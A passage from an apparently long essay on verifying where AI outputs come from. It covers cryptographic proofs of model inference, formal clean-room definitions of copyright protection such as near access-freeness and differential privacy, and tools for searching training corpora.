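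Honest students can also produce logs that look like copying. *Detecting contract cheating using learning analytics* (2019) reports that patterns of typing bursts and speed separated free writing from two transcription tasks, in one of which participants copied out their own essays. A student who drafts by hand and then types it up might therefore produce a log much like that of someone copying from a website.

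The largest gap in a typing log is that, unlike an access log, it doesn't list sources. A student can read an AI-written essay on her phone, put each sentence into her own words and type the result with genuine pauses and corrections. The log will correctly show that she composed the sentences, but not what she read. The same is true if she paraphrases an article from memory.

### Proving that a model produced a reply

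A language model's input is easier to record than a student's reading. In a single run, everything the model can use is in its prompt or its weights. An overseer who knows exactly what both were, and that the reply was computed from them, knows everything the model had access to when it produced that reply. At present, a customer of an online model has to trust the provider about all of this, including which model answered.

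One solution is secure hardware, in which a processor hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer compares that hash with the hash of the software she expected. She has to trust the manufacturer, and trust the chip to protect its key and sign only hashes of software it loaded. Nikon's customers relied on their cameras in much the same way.

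The alternative is a cryptographic proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without containing them. It can then send each reply with a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. A proof that also keeps the weights secret is called a zero-knowledge proof.

Checking a proof has to be much easier than rerunning the model. One method that makes this possible is the sumcheck protocol, which lets someone verify a sum over a huge number of terms without adding them up. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses it to prove a model's matrix multiplications, among other steps.

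Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + y, and suppose the prover claims that its values add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 2, 1 and 6, so the claim is true. The verifier can check it in these steps:

1. The prover adds up the terms over y only and sends the result, 7x + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 36, so 36 is the new claim.
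3. The prover sends the original formula with x = 5, which is 16y + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 3. The formula gives 58, and she confirms that g(5, 3) is also 58.

If the prover had claimed 10, it would have needed a false formula in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random x would almost certainly expose the false formula later. The method saves no work with four terms, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. Solberg's system picks its random numbers for this part from a set of about 2^124, so the prover has no realistic chance of a lucky guess.

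### What the proofs cost

These proofs were recently far too slow for ordinary use. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on a model for which an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to handle 1,000 tokens.

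The next table compares FlashProve with Solberg's Sable. Most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token) |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 110 tokens a second |
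| Cost relative to running the model | 41 to 50 times the time | About 72 to 94 times the processor time |
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check it on one core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

The two systems ran on different hardware and measured their overhead against different software, so their figures in the table are not directly comparable. Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is affordable for a disputed essay or a mathematical result but expensive for every message to a chatbot. Each proof also reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model, so he recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

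Faster checks provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to all the intermediate values of a run in 5.8 milliseconds and then opens only the values along a path through the network. An earlier full proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388.3 seconds. Checking one path can miss a change elsewhere, so the protocol works more like a random inspection, as in Saunders's proposal to read a few books from the library.

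### The model in the proof and the model in use

Both Sable and FlashProve prove the output of an integer version of the model. Ordinary models use floating-point numbers. The computer rounds these at each step, so the result can depend on the order in which it adds them. A tiny difference may change one word and then every word after it.

Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of the positions in a test text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 83.2% for the ordinary version. The integer version is therefore usable, but because its output can differ from the ordinary version's, a provider who wants to prove its replies has to serve the integer version from the start.

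A FlashProve proof will rarely fit a reply that already exists. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's team scored 192 replies from ordinary inference against FlashProve's integer model. None matched that model's top choice at every token. Even if the two versions had a 93% chance of agreeing at each token, independent of the others, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than once in a thousand attempts. Nobody could therefore use such a proof on essays and programs already in dispute, although the mismatch does not suggest that anyone swapped the model.

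FlashProve's main benchmark checked one generated token per request. It can also check a whole reply under a looser rule, which accepts some tokens other than the model's first choice and so gives weaker assurance. Solberg's system covers every token, including random choices, which it derives from a number the customer supplies. It also proves that the reply stopped where the settings required, since a provider could otherwise cut an answer short. Solberg points out that FlashProve would accept a shortened reply as complete. FlashProve is a rival to his own system, though he also credits it with smaller proofs and better protection of the weights.

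The customer still has to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove properties of FlashProve's protocol, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the fast program all match. The fast program gave the same result as the slower, formally verified one on every test proof. According to Ticong, Anthropic describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

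In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove most of these restrictions. The preprint describes proofs that work for ordinary floating-point serving with random sampling and take 10.1 milliseconds to check. Song is an independent researcher working alone, and the claims go far beyond what the larger teams report, so others need to test them. The system is also designed to keep hidden prompts and reasoning secret. This suits companies with confidential instructions but is a drawback for originality checks, because the hidden prompt could contain the source that was copied.

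### A text that carries evidence of an internal state

An overseer might want to know how a model arrived at an answer, as well as which model produced it. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) tested whether the wording of a text could carry evidence of the internal path the model took to produce it. The experiment used two tiny models, with 12,648 and 546,088 parameters, that had learned an arithmetic task.

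The models compute two intermediate numbers between 0 and 15, and the answer is the remainder after dividing the second by 8. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, the intermediate numbers are 4 and 5, and the answer is 5. When Belay replaced the 4 with 12, the next number became 13, which also leaves a remainder of 5, so the model reached the same answer by a different path.

Trusted software recorded each intermediate number and protected the record with an HMAC, a short code calculated from the record and a secret key. The first number then determined which interchangeable words, such as "here" or "now" at the start of a sentence, were slightly more likely to appear in an accompanying report. A detector identified the number from the pattern of words across eight reports. For each model, it succeeded on all 128 pairs of runs in an open test and all 128 in a sealed one.

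This would be what an originality check needs if the two paths were "worked it out" and "remembered it", but Belay built the models so that every answer had to pass through those two numbers. He also trained similar models on the answers alone and looked for the first number inside one of them, using simple classifiers at 20 places. The best classifier identified it only 23.8% of the time, which is better than the 6.25% expected from guessing among 16 numbers but too low for the method to continue. Nobody knows of a single state in a large model that means "this sentence came from memory", so the software has nothing to record yet.

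The word pattern also adds no security. If the recording software produces a false record, the text will carry that false record. Belay notes that storing the protected record separately, where possible, is simpler and stronger.

### The statement that a proof supports

Suppose a student submits an essay on *Hamlet* with a proof from a system like Solberg's. The proof supports the claim that the model with these committed weights, run as a specified integer function with these settings and a random seed derived from this number, produces exactly this essay from this prompt and stops where the settings require.

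This is stronger evidence than an ordinary access log because leaving a source out of the prompt makes the proof fail, provided that the checker sees the whole prompt. Solberg requires the customer to receive the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider put before her question. The customer also needs to get the commitment to the weights from someone other than the provider, or recompute it herself if the weights are public.

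The proof does not cover how the student wrote the prompt or chose the output. She could have pasted in a summary of someone else's essay, or run the model fifty times and chosen the result she liked best. If the model is an agent that searches the web, each search result becomes part of a later prompt. A proof of the later run shows that the model received that text, but not that the text came from the website named in the log. The website or an independent recorder would have to sign the text to prove its source.

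The proof does not show whether an output was memorized. If the model recites a critic's essay from memory, the proof still passes, because the recitation is the correct output of the committed weights for that prompt. The commitment fixes the weights but does not record which books, programs or proofs the model was trained on. Researchers are developing separate proofs about training, such as *zkLLMPoT* (2026). The commitment does let an examiner test the same weights for memorized passages later and know that the provider has not replaced the model.

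## Mathematical definitions of a clean room for trained models

An examiner could test whether an essay came from a book in a model's training data by comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the book. If the second model were about as likely to write the same essay, the book would have made little difference. The second model corresponds to the second team in a human clean room, except that it may be hypothetical. Since 2023, computer scientists have based formal definitions on this comparison and proved limits on how often a model that meets them can copy.

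### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed the first mathematical definition of a clean room for trained models, near access-freeness (NAF). For each copyrighted work c in the training data, they consider a "safe" model trained without c. The safe model could still produce something like c by chance, but this is extremely unlikely for anything longer than a few words. Such output would be an independent creation, which US copyright law allows.

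The actual model, p, is k-near access-free if the following holds for every prompt x, every work c and every possible output y:

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the actual model answers x with y, and safe_c(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. Summing this inequality over all outputs substantially similar to c gives the main result, which is that the actual model's chance of producing such an output is at most 2^k times the safe model's.

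As an invented example, suppose someone asks for a poem about the sea, and the safe model has a one in a trillion chance of writing something similar to a particular published poem. If k is 10, the actual model's chance is at most 1,024 times as high, or about one in a billion. If k is 40, the multiplier is about 1.1 trillion, which puts the limit above 1, so it doesn't constrain the actual model's chance at all.

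This approach handles paraphrase better than text matching does. Barak (2023) explains in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that k limits how many bits of information can leak from c into the output, however they are disguised. The safe model would also hardly ever write a reworded copy of the poem. Somebody still has to decide which outputs count as similar, but the limit holds whatever they decide.

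NAF does not restrict copying from the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the safe model will repeat it, so the actual model may too. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor. An access log would record that kind of copying, so the log and the NAF guarantee complement each other as evidence.

NAF also does not restrict what the weights contain. A model could store its entire training set and still satisfy the definition if it never reproduced any of it. Whether such weights are themselves a copy is a separate legal question. Lemley and Cooper report that some courts have rejected the claim that a model is by definition a derivative of everything it was trained on.

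### Combining two half-trained models

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation, but the method of Vyas and colleagues needs only two models. They split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. For any work c, the model trained on the half without c serves as the safe model. To combine the two models, they take the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

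The following table adapts an example from their paper, in which each model recites a memorized work half the time. The probabilities are rounded.

| Output | Model trained on first half | Model trained on second half | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem A, from the first half | 0.5 | 10^−12 | 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 |
| Poem B, from the second half | 10^−12 | 0.5 | 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−12 |
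| A new poem about the sea | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A new poem about a harbour | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Both half-trained models copy half the time, but the combined model almost never does. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each output gives a sum of about 0.5, so scaling doubles them and k is 1. If the two models agreed less, the scaling factor would be larger. A sum of 0.001 would make it 1,000 and k about 10.

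Vyas and colleagues also tested a version that starts from a model trained on all the data and rejects any output to which this model assigns a much higher probability than a model trained on half the data does. They added many copies of two pictures to a training set of small images. The model trained on all the data reproduced both pictures, but the filtered version reproduced neither.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger language models. The method runs TinyComma, a small safe model trained only on openly licensed text, alongside a stronger model that may have memorized protected books. For each token, it mixes the two models' predictions, and a budget limits how far the mixture may depart from TinyComma's predictions. Unused budget carries over to later tokens, and the starting budget is smaller if the stronger model shows signs of having memorized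 the prompt.

On passages from 16 novels, the method closed up to 75% of the gap in measured copying between the stronger model and the safe one, while keeping nearly the original fluency. With Llama 3.1 70B as the stronger model, it added only about 10% overhead. The guarantee is weaker than the one above because the budget normally limits an average over possible outputs, which a rare output can exceed.

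### A model that files books under their ideas

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026), a revision of a 2025 paper, shows that a near access-free model can still copy whole works. Cohen starts with an artificial model that is easy to analyse. During training, a program writes a short description of the ideas in each work and stores the full text under that description. It also trains an ordinary language model on the same data. When a prompt matches a description, the combined system returns a work stored under it, word for word. Otherwise the ordinary model answers.

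Cohen's example is the Dr. Seuss book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* A user who may never have heard of the book could receive all of it by asking for rhyming advice about getting through life, facing fear and loneliness, and being in charge of one's actions. Her prompt contains none of Dr. Seuss's wording, and copyright doesn't protect the ideas she described.

The access log for this run would list only her prompt, so even a perfect log that lists no sources does not rule out complete copying.

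Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if some fixed procedure, given only a work's ideas, can use the resulting models to reproduce training data more than 99% of the time. The same procedure must work for every possible dataset, so the user cannot be supplying the text from memory.

No developer builds a chatbot this way, and real models memorize text much less completely. Ahmed and colleagues also got deployed models to reproduce *Harry Potter* by starting from the book's first sentence, which is wording rather than an idea. But Cohen's point is that NAF, a definition meant to guarantee protection, fails to exclude the filing cabinet.

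### Two failures of near access-freeness

One failure comes from prompts that use a work's ideas. Suppose Vyas and colleagues' procedure trains two filing-cabinet models, and Poem A is again in the first half of the data. When a user types the description of Poem A, the first model returns the poem with probability 1. The second has no file for the poem, so its ordinary model answers and gives Poem A a probability of, say, 10^−12.

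The smaller of the two probabilities is 10^−12 for Poem A and 0 for everything else. Scaling these up to a total of 1 makes the combined model certain to output Poem A. The theorem allows this because k can vary with the prompt. For this prompt k is about 40, and 2^40 times 10^−12 is more than 1.

Requiring a small k for every prompt is not enough, because a model can meet that requirement and still leak its training data over many queries. In Cohen's other counterexample, the safe model answers every prompt with a random character out of 256, so it cannot be copying anything. The actual model does the same, except that when the prompt is a number n, it returns the n-th character of its training data. The safe model would return that character with probability 1/256, or 2^−8, so the actual model satisfies the definition with k = 8. A user can still recover a 500,000-character novel from the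 training data with 500,000 prompts.

Lowering k only slows this extraction. With k = 0.1, the model can return the correct bit of its training data 53.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the user asks for each bit about 5,400 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of getting that bit wrong is below one in a million. The definition limits only what each answer can reveal, so a user can still recover the data by combining many answers. *The Access–Similarity Lens*, by Saha, Huang and colleagues, extends this counterexample to show that an attacker can recover a chosen work however small k is.

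Cohen reviews an experiment by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models with a filter like the one Vyas and colleagues proposed. When the prompt was the target picture's original caption, the model produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Prompts designed for the attack raised this to 8.52%. When the attacker asked repeatedly and kept the closest match, the rates were 13.64% with original captions and 77.36% with the designed prompts.

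Cohen considers the single-prompt rates more important, because an attacker who can recognise the closest match must already have the picture. The researchers also fixed the share of outputs the filter accepted instead of fixing k, so Vyas and colleagues' theorem doesn't directly apply to their version. Cohen takes the results as strong evidence of a weakness in the filter, but not as a refutation of NAF, which he accepts may give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

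### Blameless users and clean training

People usually refine their prompts, combine several answers and edit the result. Cohen therefore bases his own definition on the final work that a user produces after any number of exchanges with a model. He asks whether the user would have copied a work if the model had never been trained on it.

Scrubbing a dataset D of a work c, written scrub(D, c), means removing c and everything that stems from it, such as translations and parodies. Altai likewise kept its programmers away from both ADAPTER and the old version of OSCAR. Cohen assumes that someone can say which works stem from which and which are substantially similar. Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022) tried to define similarity mathematically in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, but Cohen leaves the definition to the courts.

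His definition compares two situations. In the real world, the user works with a model trained on D. In the imagined clean room, she does exactly the same things with a model trained on scrub(D, c). The definition uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C | All works currently under copyright |
| C₋D | Those works in C from which nothing in D stems |
| SubSim(S) | Everything substantially similar to some work in the set S |
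| τ(S) | The chance that the user's final work is in S, in the real world |
| τ₋c(S) | The same chance in the clean room for c |

A user is **β-blameless** if τ₋c(SubSim(C₋D ∪ {c})) ≤ β for every work c, whatever else she knows. This means that when she uses a model that has never had access to c, she has at most a β chance of producing something similar to c or to any other protected work that the full dataset gave no access to.

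Training is **(κ, β)-clean** if τ(SubSim(C)) ≤ κ for every β-blameless user. This means that when such a user works with the real model, the probability of producing something similar to a copyrighted work is at most κ.

The filing cabinet fails this test because the user who described the Dr. Seuss book receives the whole text. With a model that lacked the book, she would almost never have produced that text, so in an ordinary case she is blameless. Cohen proves that no tainted training method can be clean, on the reasonable assumption that people can express the same ideas in many dissimilar ways.

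Under Cohen's definition, a blameless user may own the book or know it by heart, as long as she wouldn't copy it in the clean room. The definition doesn't protect someone who would copy it there from memory, even unconsciously. A songwriter in George Harrison's position might reproduce "He's So Fine" with a model trained without the song, and the copying would count as his.

### Differential privacy and golden data

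Cohen proves that training is clean if it is differentially private and the dataset is "golden". Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose records are in a database. It requires that adding or removing any one item have little effect on the result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible trained models:

Pr[Train(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Train(D′) is in S] + δ

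The number ε limits how much one item can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually meet this condition by limiting each item's effect on the weights and adding random noise during training.

A dataset is golden if no more than one item in it stems from any one copyrighted work. It may contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of the cover, but not both. It may contain any number of parodies of the *Mona Lisa*, because that painting is out of copyright.

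Golden data matters because differential privacy limits the influence of one item at a time. If ten items reproduce the same poem, removing all ten can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^(10ε), compared with e^ε for removing one. With ε = 5, those factors are about 5 × 10^21 and about 148.

The proof has three steps:

1. Scrubbing a golden dataset of a work c removes at most one item. By differential privacy, the user's chance of copying c in the real world is therefore at most e^ε times her chance in the clean room, plus δ. If she is β-blameless, this is at most e^ε · β + δ.
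2. Let N_D be the number of copyrighted works from which something in the dataset stems. Adding up the limits for all of them gives N_D · (e^ε · β + δ).
3. Her chance of copying any other copyrighted work is at most β, because the dataset gave the model no access to those works.

Together, these give Cohen's theorem, in which training is (κ, β)-clean whenever

κ ≥ (e^ε · N_D + 1) · β + N_D · δ

If δ is zero, this is very nearly κ = e^ε · β · N_D.

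### The size of the guarantee

Cohen illustrates the theorem with ε = 5 and N_D = 200,000. In his example, Stephen King accepts a copying risk of κ = 10^−9 for his next bestseller, while someone writing a wedding toast accepts κ = 0.1. Cohen states that King needs β to be about 10^−15 and the toast writer about 10^−6. But e^5 × 200,000 is about 30 million, so the theorem requires about 3 × 10^−17 for King and 3 × 10^−9 for the toast writer, even with δ at zero.

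With Cohen's figure of 10^−15, the limit on King's risk is 3 × 10^−8, 30 times what he was willing to accept. With 10^−6, the limit on the toast writer's risk is about 30, which gives her no guarantee because no probability can be higher than 1.

Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of 10^−6 or 10^−9, but has no measurements. The next table uses the more favourable value, 10^−9, and sets δ to zero.

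| ε | Copyrighted works, N_D | Limit on the risk of copying, κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200,000 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 20,000 | 0.30% |
| 1 | 200,000 | 0.054% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.0054% |

A 3% limit might be acceptable for a wedding toast but not for a novel. A smaller ε helps considerably but usually requires more noise, which tends to make the model worse.

The allowance δ must also be tiny, because the theorem multiplies it by N_D. Saha and colleagues used a δ of 10^−5 in their experiments, and with 200,000 works that term alone would be 2. King would need a δ below 5 × 10^−15.

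The true risk may be much lower than these limits. Cohen's proof adds up the risks for all 200,000 works as if each were relevant to every user. But a realistic picture of a bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat, so someone who wants a picture of a bird should only risk copying other pictures of birds. If only 50 works were relevant, the 3% limit would fall to 0.0007%. Cohen expects such an improvement to be possible under extra assumptions about ideas and similarity, but hasn't proved it.

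### Objections from copyright law

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, object that copyright law doesn't work the way NAF assumes. A defendant who copied from the plaintiff can't escape liability by arguing that he would otherwise have copied the same thing from someone else, and NAF's comparison with a safe model looks like the same kind of argument.

Cohen agrees that NAF would fail as a legal defence. If a model's output is similar to a book in its training data, the defendant had access to the book through the model, even if a model without access might have written the same thing. In his view, any protection from NAF comes from making similar outputs rare. This is useful before a dispute begins, but of little help to someone already in court over an output that resembles the book.

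Cohen's theorem isn't a legal defence. Even unconscious copying can infringe, so a blameless user may still have to pay. Cohen suggests that the model's provider should compensate the user if the copied work appeared too often in the training data. Experts could check this by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user did or thought.

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that both NAF and differential privacy are too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. They are too strict because copyright law lets people borrow facts, ideas and methods, and sometimes even protected wording. One court allowed the broadcaster CBS to draw heavily on an author's theories about the capture of the gangster John Dillinger. If those theories appeared in only one book, combining two models that were each trained on half the data would suppress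 the theories along with the book's wording, because only one model would have been trained on that book.

Choosing more permissive safe models doesn't easily solve this. Suppose the safe model for a song was trained on the song and writes a lawful parody of it with probability 1 in 1,000. The safe model for an unrelated novel wasn't trained on the song and writes the same parody with probability 10^−12. A near access-free model has to stay close to every safe model, so with k = 10 it can write the parody at most about once in a billion attempts. Elkin-Koren and colleagues conclude that the final model can use the song only if all the safe models were trained on it too.

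The definitions can be too lenient because a model may learn protected expression from a derivative of a work. Andy Warhol made portraits of the singer Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits could reproduce elements of her photograph even if the photograph itself was left out of the training data. Openly licensed data can have the same problem. Cohen points out that even a licensed derivative can lead a model to copy the original without permission.

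Cohen accepts these points, except that he calls the idea that anyone wants to reduce copyright to privacy a straw man. He wants conditions sufficient to prevent copying, so excessive strictness reduces usefulness but does not invalidate the guarantee. Leniency would invalidate it, which is why scrubbing removes derivatives and why a golden dataset may include Goldsmith's photograph or one of Warhol's portraits, but not both. This is a good answer to the charge of leniency, but strictness is still a serious drawback for a developer who wants the model to provide information that only one book contains.

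*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the related criticism that research in this area often treats memorization, a technical property of a model, as copying in the legal sense.

### Expression and ideas

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind would cover only expression. Cohen's definition lets the user start with a complete description of the ideas in someone else's work. A model could therefore restate the central argument of a published essay on *Hamlet* in entirely new words without violating these definitions. Christiano's overseer, who wanted original analysis, would still reject the model's essay. For the same reason, the theorems can't establish whether Aletheia rediscovered a proof or remembered its main idea.

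Cohen leaves "substantially similar" open, so in principle an overseer could count any essay with the same argument as similar. But the dataset would then be golden only if each argument appeared in it no more than once. Developers would have to exclude every textbook that explained a result already in another document, and every essay that repeated an earlier critic's reading of *Hamlet*. Differential privacy would also prevent the model from learning much from the one document left for each argument. A model can become knowledgeable under the copyright version of the theorem because it can learn common ideas from many differently worded sources.

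### The cost of golden data

Removing exact duplicates from a dataset is difficult, and making it golden is much harder because someone has to judge whether any two items derive from the same protected work, which may not be in the dataset. Cohen thinks this is feasible but expensive for tens of thousands of items, and hopeless for the data needed to train a large model from scratch. He suggests commissioning new works with known sources, or requiring data suppliers to document which works their material derives from.

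He considers fine-tuning an existing model more promising because it needs less data, but the theorem would then cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorized *Harry Potter*, removing the book from the fine-tuning data would not remove it from the model. A user who received passages from the book would also receive them in the clean room, so she would count as blameworthy under the definition even though the original model was the source of the copying. The guarantee would be much more meaningful if the original model had also been trained on carefully chosen data.

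Saha and colleagues fine-tuned a language model and an image model with and without differential privacy, then tried to detect which works the models had been trained on and to reconstruct them. Differential privacy made both attacks much less successful, while the filter based on NAF made little difference. But on one collection of writing prompts, differential privacy with ε = 5 lowered the language model's fluency score from 3.86 to 3.58. The detection results aren't a fair test of NAF, which was never meant to hide whether a work was in the training data, but the reconstruction results are evidence against the filter.

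Saha and colleagues also object that outsiders can't audit claims based on either NAF or Cohen's definition, so a dishonest provider could exaggerate its level of protection. Cohen concedes that nobody can check whether a user is blameless, not even the user. He believes that careful people can avoid copying works they know well, but admits that he has no good argument for this.

Saha and colleagues propose an alternative in which a provider claims that no attack can detect or reconstruct a work more often than a stated rate. Anyone can refute the claim by building an attack that exceeds that rate. Even if every known attack fails, the claim may be false, because a better attack may exist.

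Cohen's theorem also depends on how the provider trained the model, which a user can't observe. She has to trust the provider's claim that it used differential privacy with the stated ε and that the dataset was golden. She would need evidence even for the simpler claim that a particular book was left out of the training data.

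## Records of what a model was trained on

To rule out copying from memory, an examiner has to know whether a work, or anything derived from it, was in the model's training data. She can't learn this from access logs, sandboxes or proofs about a single run, because they only cover what happened after training. A few developers publish everything they trained a model on, which lets her search it for the work.

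### Searching a published corpus

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's reply with all of that data. For the largest OLMo model, the data consists of 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. In a test on 98 conversations, where replies averaged 458 tokens, a search took about 4.5 seconds.

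The tool is fast because the researchers sorted the corpus in advance. Suppose the whole corpus is "the cat sat on the mat". They list the text from each word to the end and put the list in alphabetical order:

- cat sat on the mat
- mat
- on the mat
- sat on the mat
- the cat sat on the mat
- the mat

If the model writes "a dog sat on the sofa", the tool looks up where "sat on the sofa" would go in the sorted list, which is just after "sat on the mat". The longest match must be with one of the two neighbouring entries, so the tool finds "sat on the" with a single look-up. In a list of 4.6 trillion entries, that look-up takes about 42 steps, because each step halves the number of entries left to search.

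OLMoTrace then processes a reply as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the stretches made up of the rarest combinations of tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, or 23 for a reply of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
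4. It merges overlapping stretches and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the conversation.

In one example, OLMo wrote a Tolkien-style story that included the phrase "I'm going on an adventure", and the tool found the same phrase in fan fiction about hobbits. In another, OLMo solved a competition problem, and one line of its working, calculating the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared in the training data.

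Neither match shows that OLMo copied, because anyone who solves the problem that way would write much the same line. How many stretches the second step keeps depends on the length of the reply, not on how unusual the matches are, so even an entirely original essay will usually have highlighted phrases. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the reply.

The tool also misses paraphrases, but an examiner who suspects a particular source can search the corpus for sentences from that source instead of from the reply. If their model's training corpus had been published, Feng and colleagues could have searched it for the blog post that contained most of the argument for Erdős-659. If they had found the post, they would have known that their model had been exposed to it, even if the model's proof was worded differently. If several of the post's distinctive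 sentences had been missing, they could have concluded that the model probably hadn't trained on the post itself.

### Tracing code with changed names

Exact matching works badly on code, because a model often adapts variable names to the user's program. Each changed name breaks a long match into shorter ones that many files share. Gurioli and colleagues' search tool handles this in two stages. A small model turns the code fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers and finds the 100 snippets in the corpus with the most similar lists. Winnowing then ranks those 100 by the fingerprints they share with the fragment.

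They tested it on fragments cut from a collection of 100,000 snippets. Each score below is the mean reciprocal rank of the true source, so a source ranked first counts as 100% and one ranked second as 50%.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Winnowing alone | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
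| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to OLMoTrace because all the fragments it was scored on had been through the renaming procedure, while the other two columns appear to come from a test in which only half had. But the two-stage search is clearly better suited to adapted code of 30 tokens or more, and it is much faster than winnowing alone on a very large corpus.

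The test doesn't show how well the search works on code that a model wrote, because the true source was always in the collection and a simple program had made the name changes. The tool returns a ranked list even when the source is missing, so someone has to decide whether the first result is the source. If it is, tracing the code's origin can be easy, because the files in The Stack v2, the public code collection used in the tests, carry permanent identifiers that lead to the original project, its history and its authors.

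### The European Union's public summary

Searches like these are impossible for most commercial models because their developers keep the training data private. But as Gurioli and colleagues explain, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, and the European Commission adopted a template for this summary in July 2025.

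A summary is the provider's own general description of the training content, and it can't be searched for a particular work. If it says the provider used a large collection of web pages, an author still doesn't know whether her essay was among them. If it names a public dataset, she can search that dataset, and finding her essay there would help show that it was included. Failing to find it wouldn't show that it was absent, because the provider could have obtained it from another source.

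Gurioli and colleagues suggest that developers who won't release their data could at least offer an index that outsiders can search. This would answer the author's question without giving away the corpus, provided the index covers everything the developer used.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can also decide in advance what to leave out. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled *The Common Pile v0.1*, eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, wikis and code. They used it to train two versions of Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

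The first version beat models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It was strong on factual knowledge and programming but weaker on two tests of common sense. The second version was competitive with Llama 2. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both on most tests. Because Qwen3 had at least 18 times as much training data, that difference doesn't show how much the restriction lowered performance.

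Comma's developers had less text available, so they repeated some of it, up to 16 times for some sources in the second version. Since models memorize duplicated passages more, a restricted corpus may make a model more likely to reproduce the works that remain. Reproducing openly licensed text is acceptable to someone worried about copyright, but the restriction doesn't help an overseer who wants to know whether a proof is original, because the earlier proof may be in an openly licensed paper.

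Openly licensed works are also hard to identify, because people sometimes upload a protected work under a licence they had no right to give. Kandpal and colleagues therefore excluded whole collections whose licence information they didn't trust, and checked the 1,000 largest web domains in their crawl by hand. They accept that some protected works may have got through.

### Indirect exposure

Leaving a work out of the training data doesn't remove what other documents reveal about it. Kandpal and colleagues mention that US government publications, which are in the public domain, may quote from books still under copyright. The Common Pile's court decisions probably include Judge Owen's ruling on "My Sweet Lord", which sets out the melody of "He's So Fine" phrase by phrase. A model could learn the tune from that ruling without training on the song itself.

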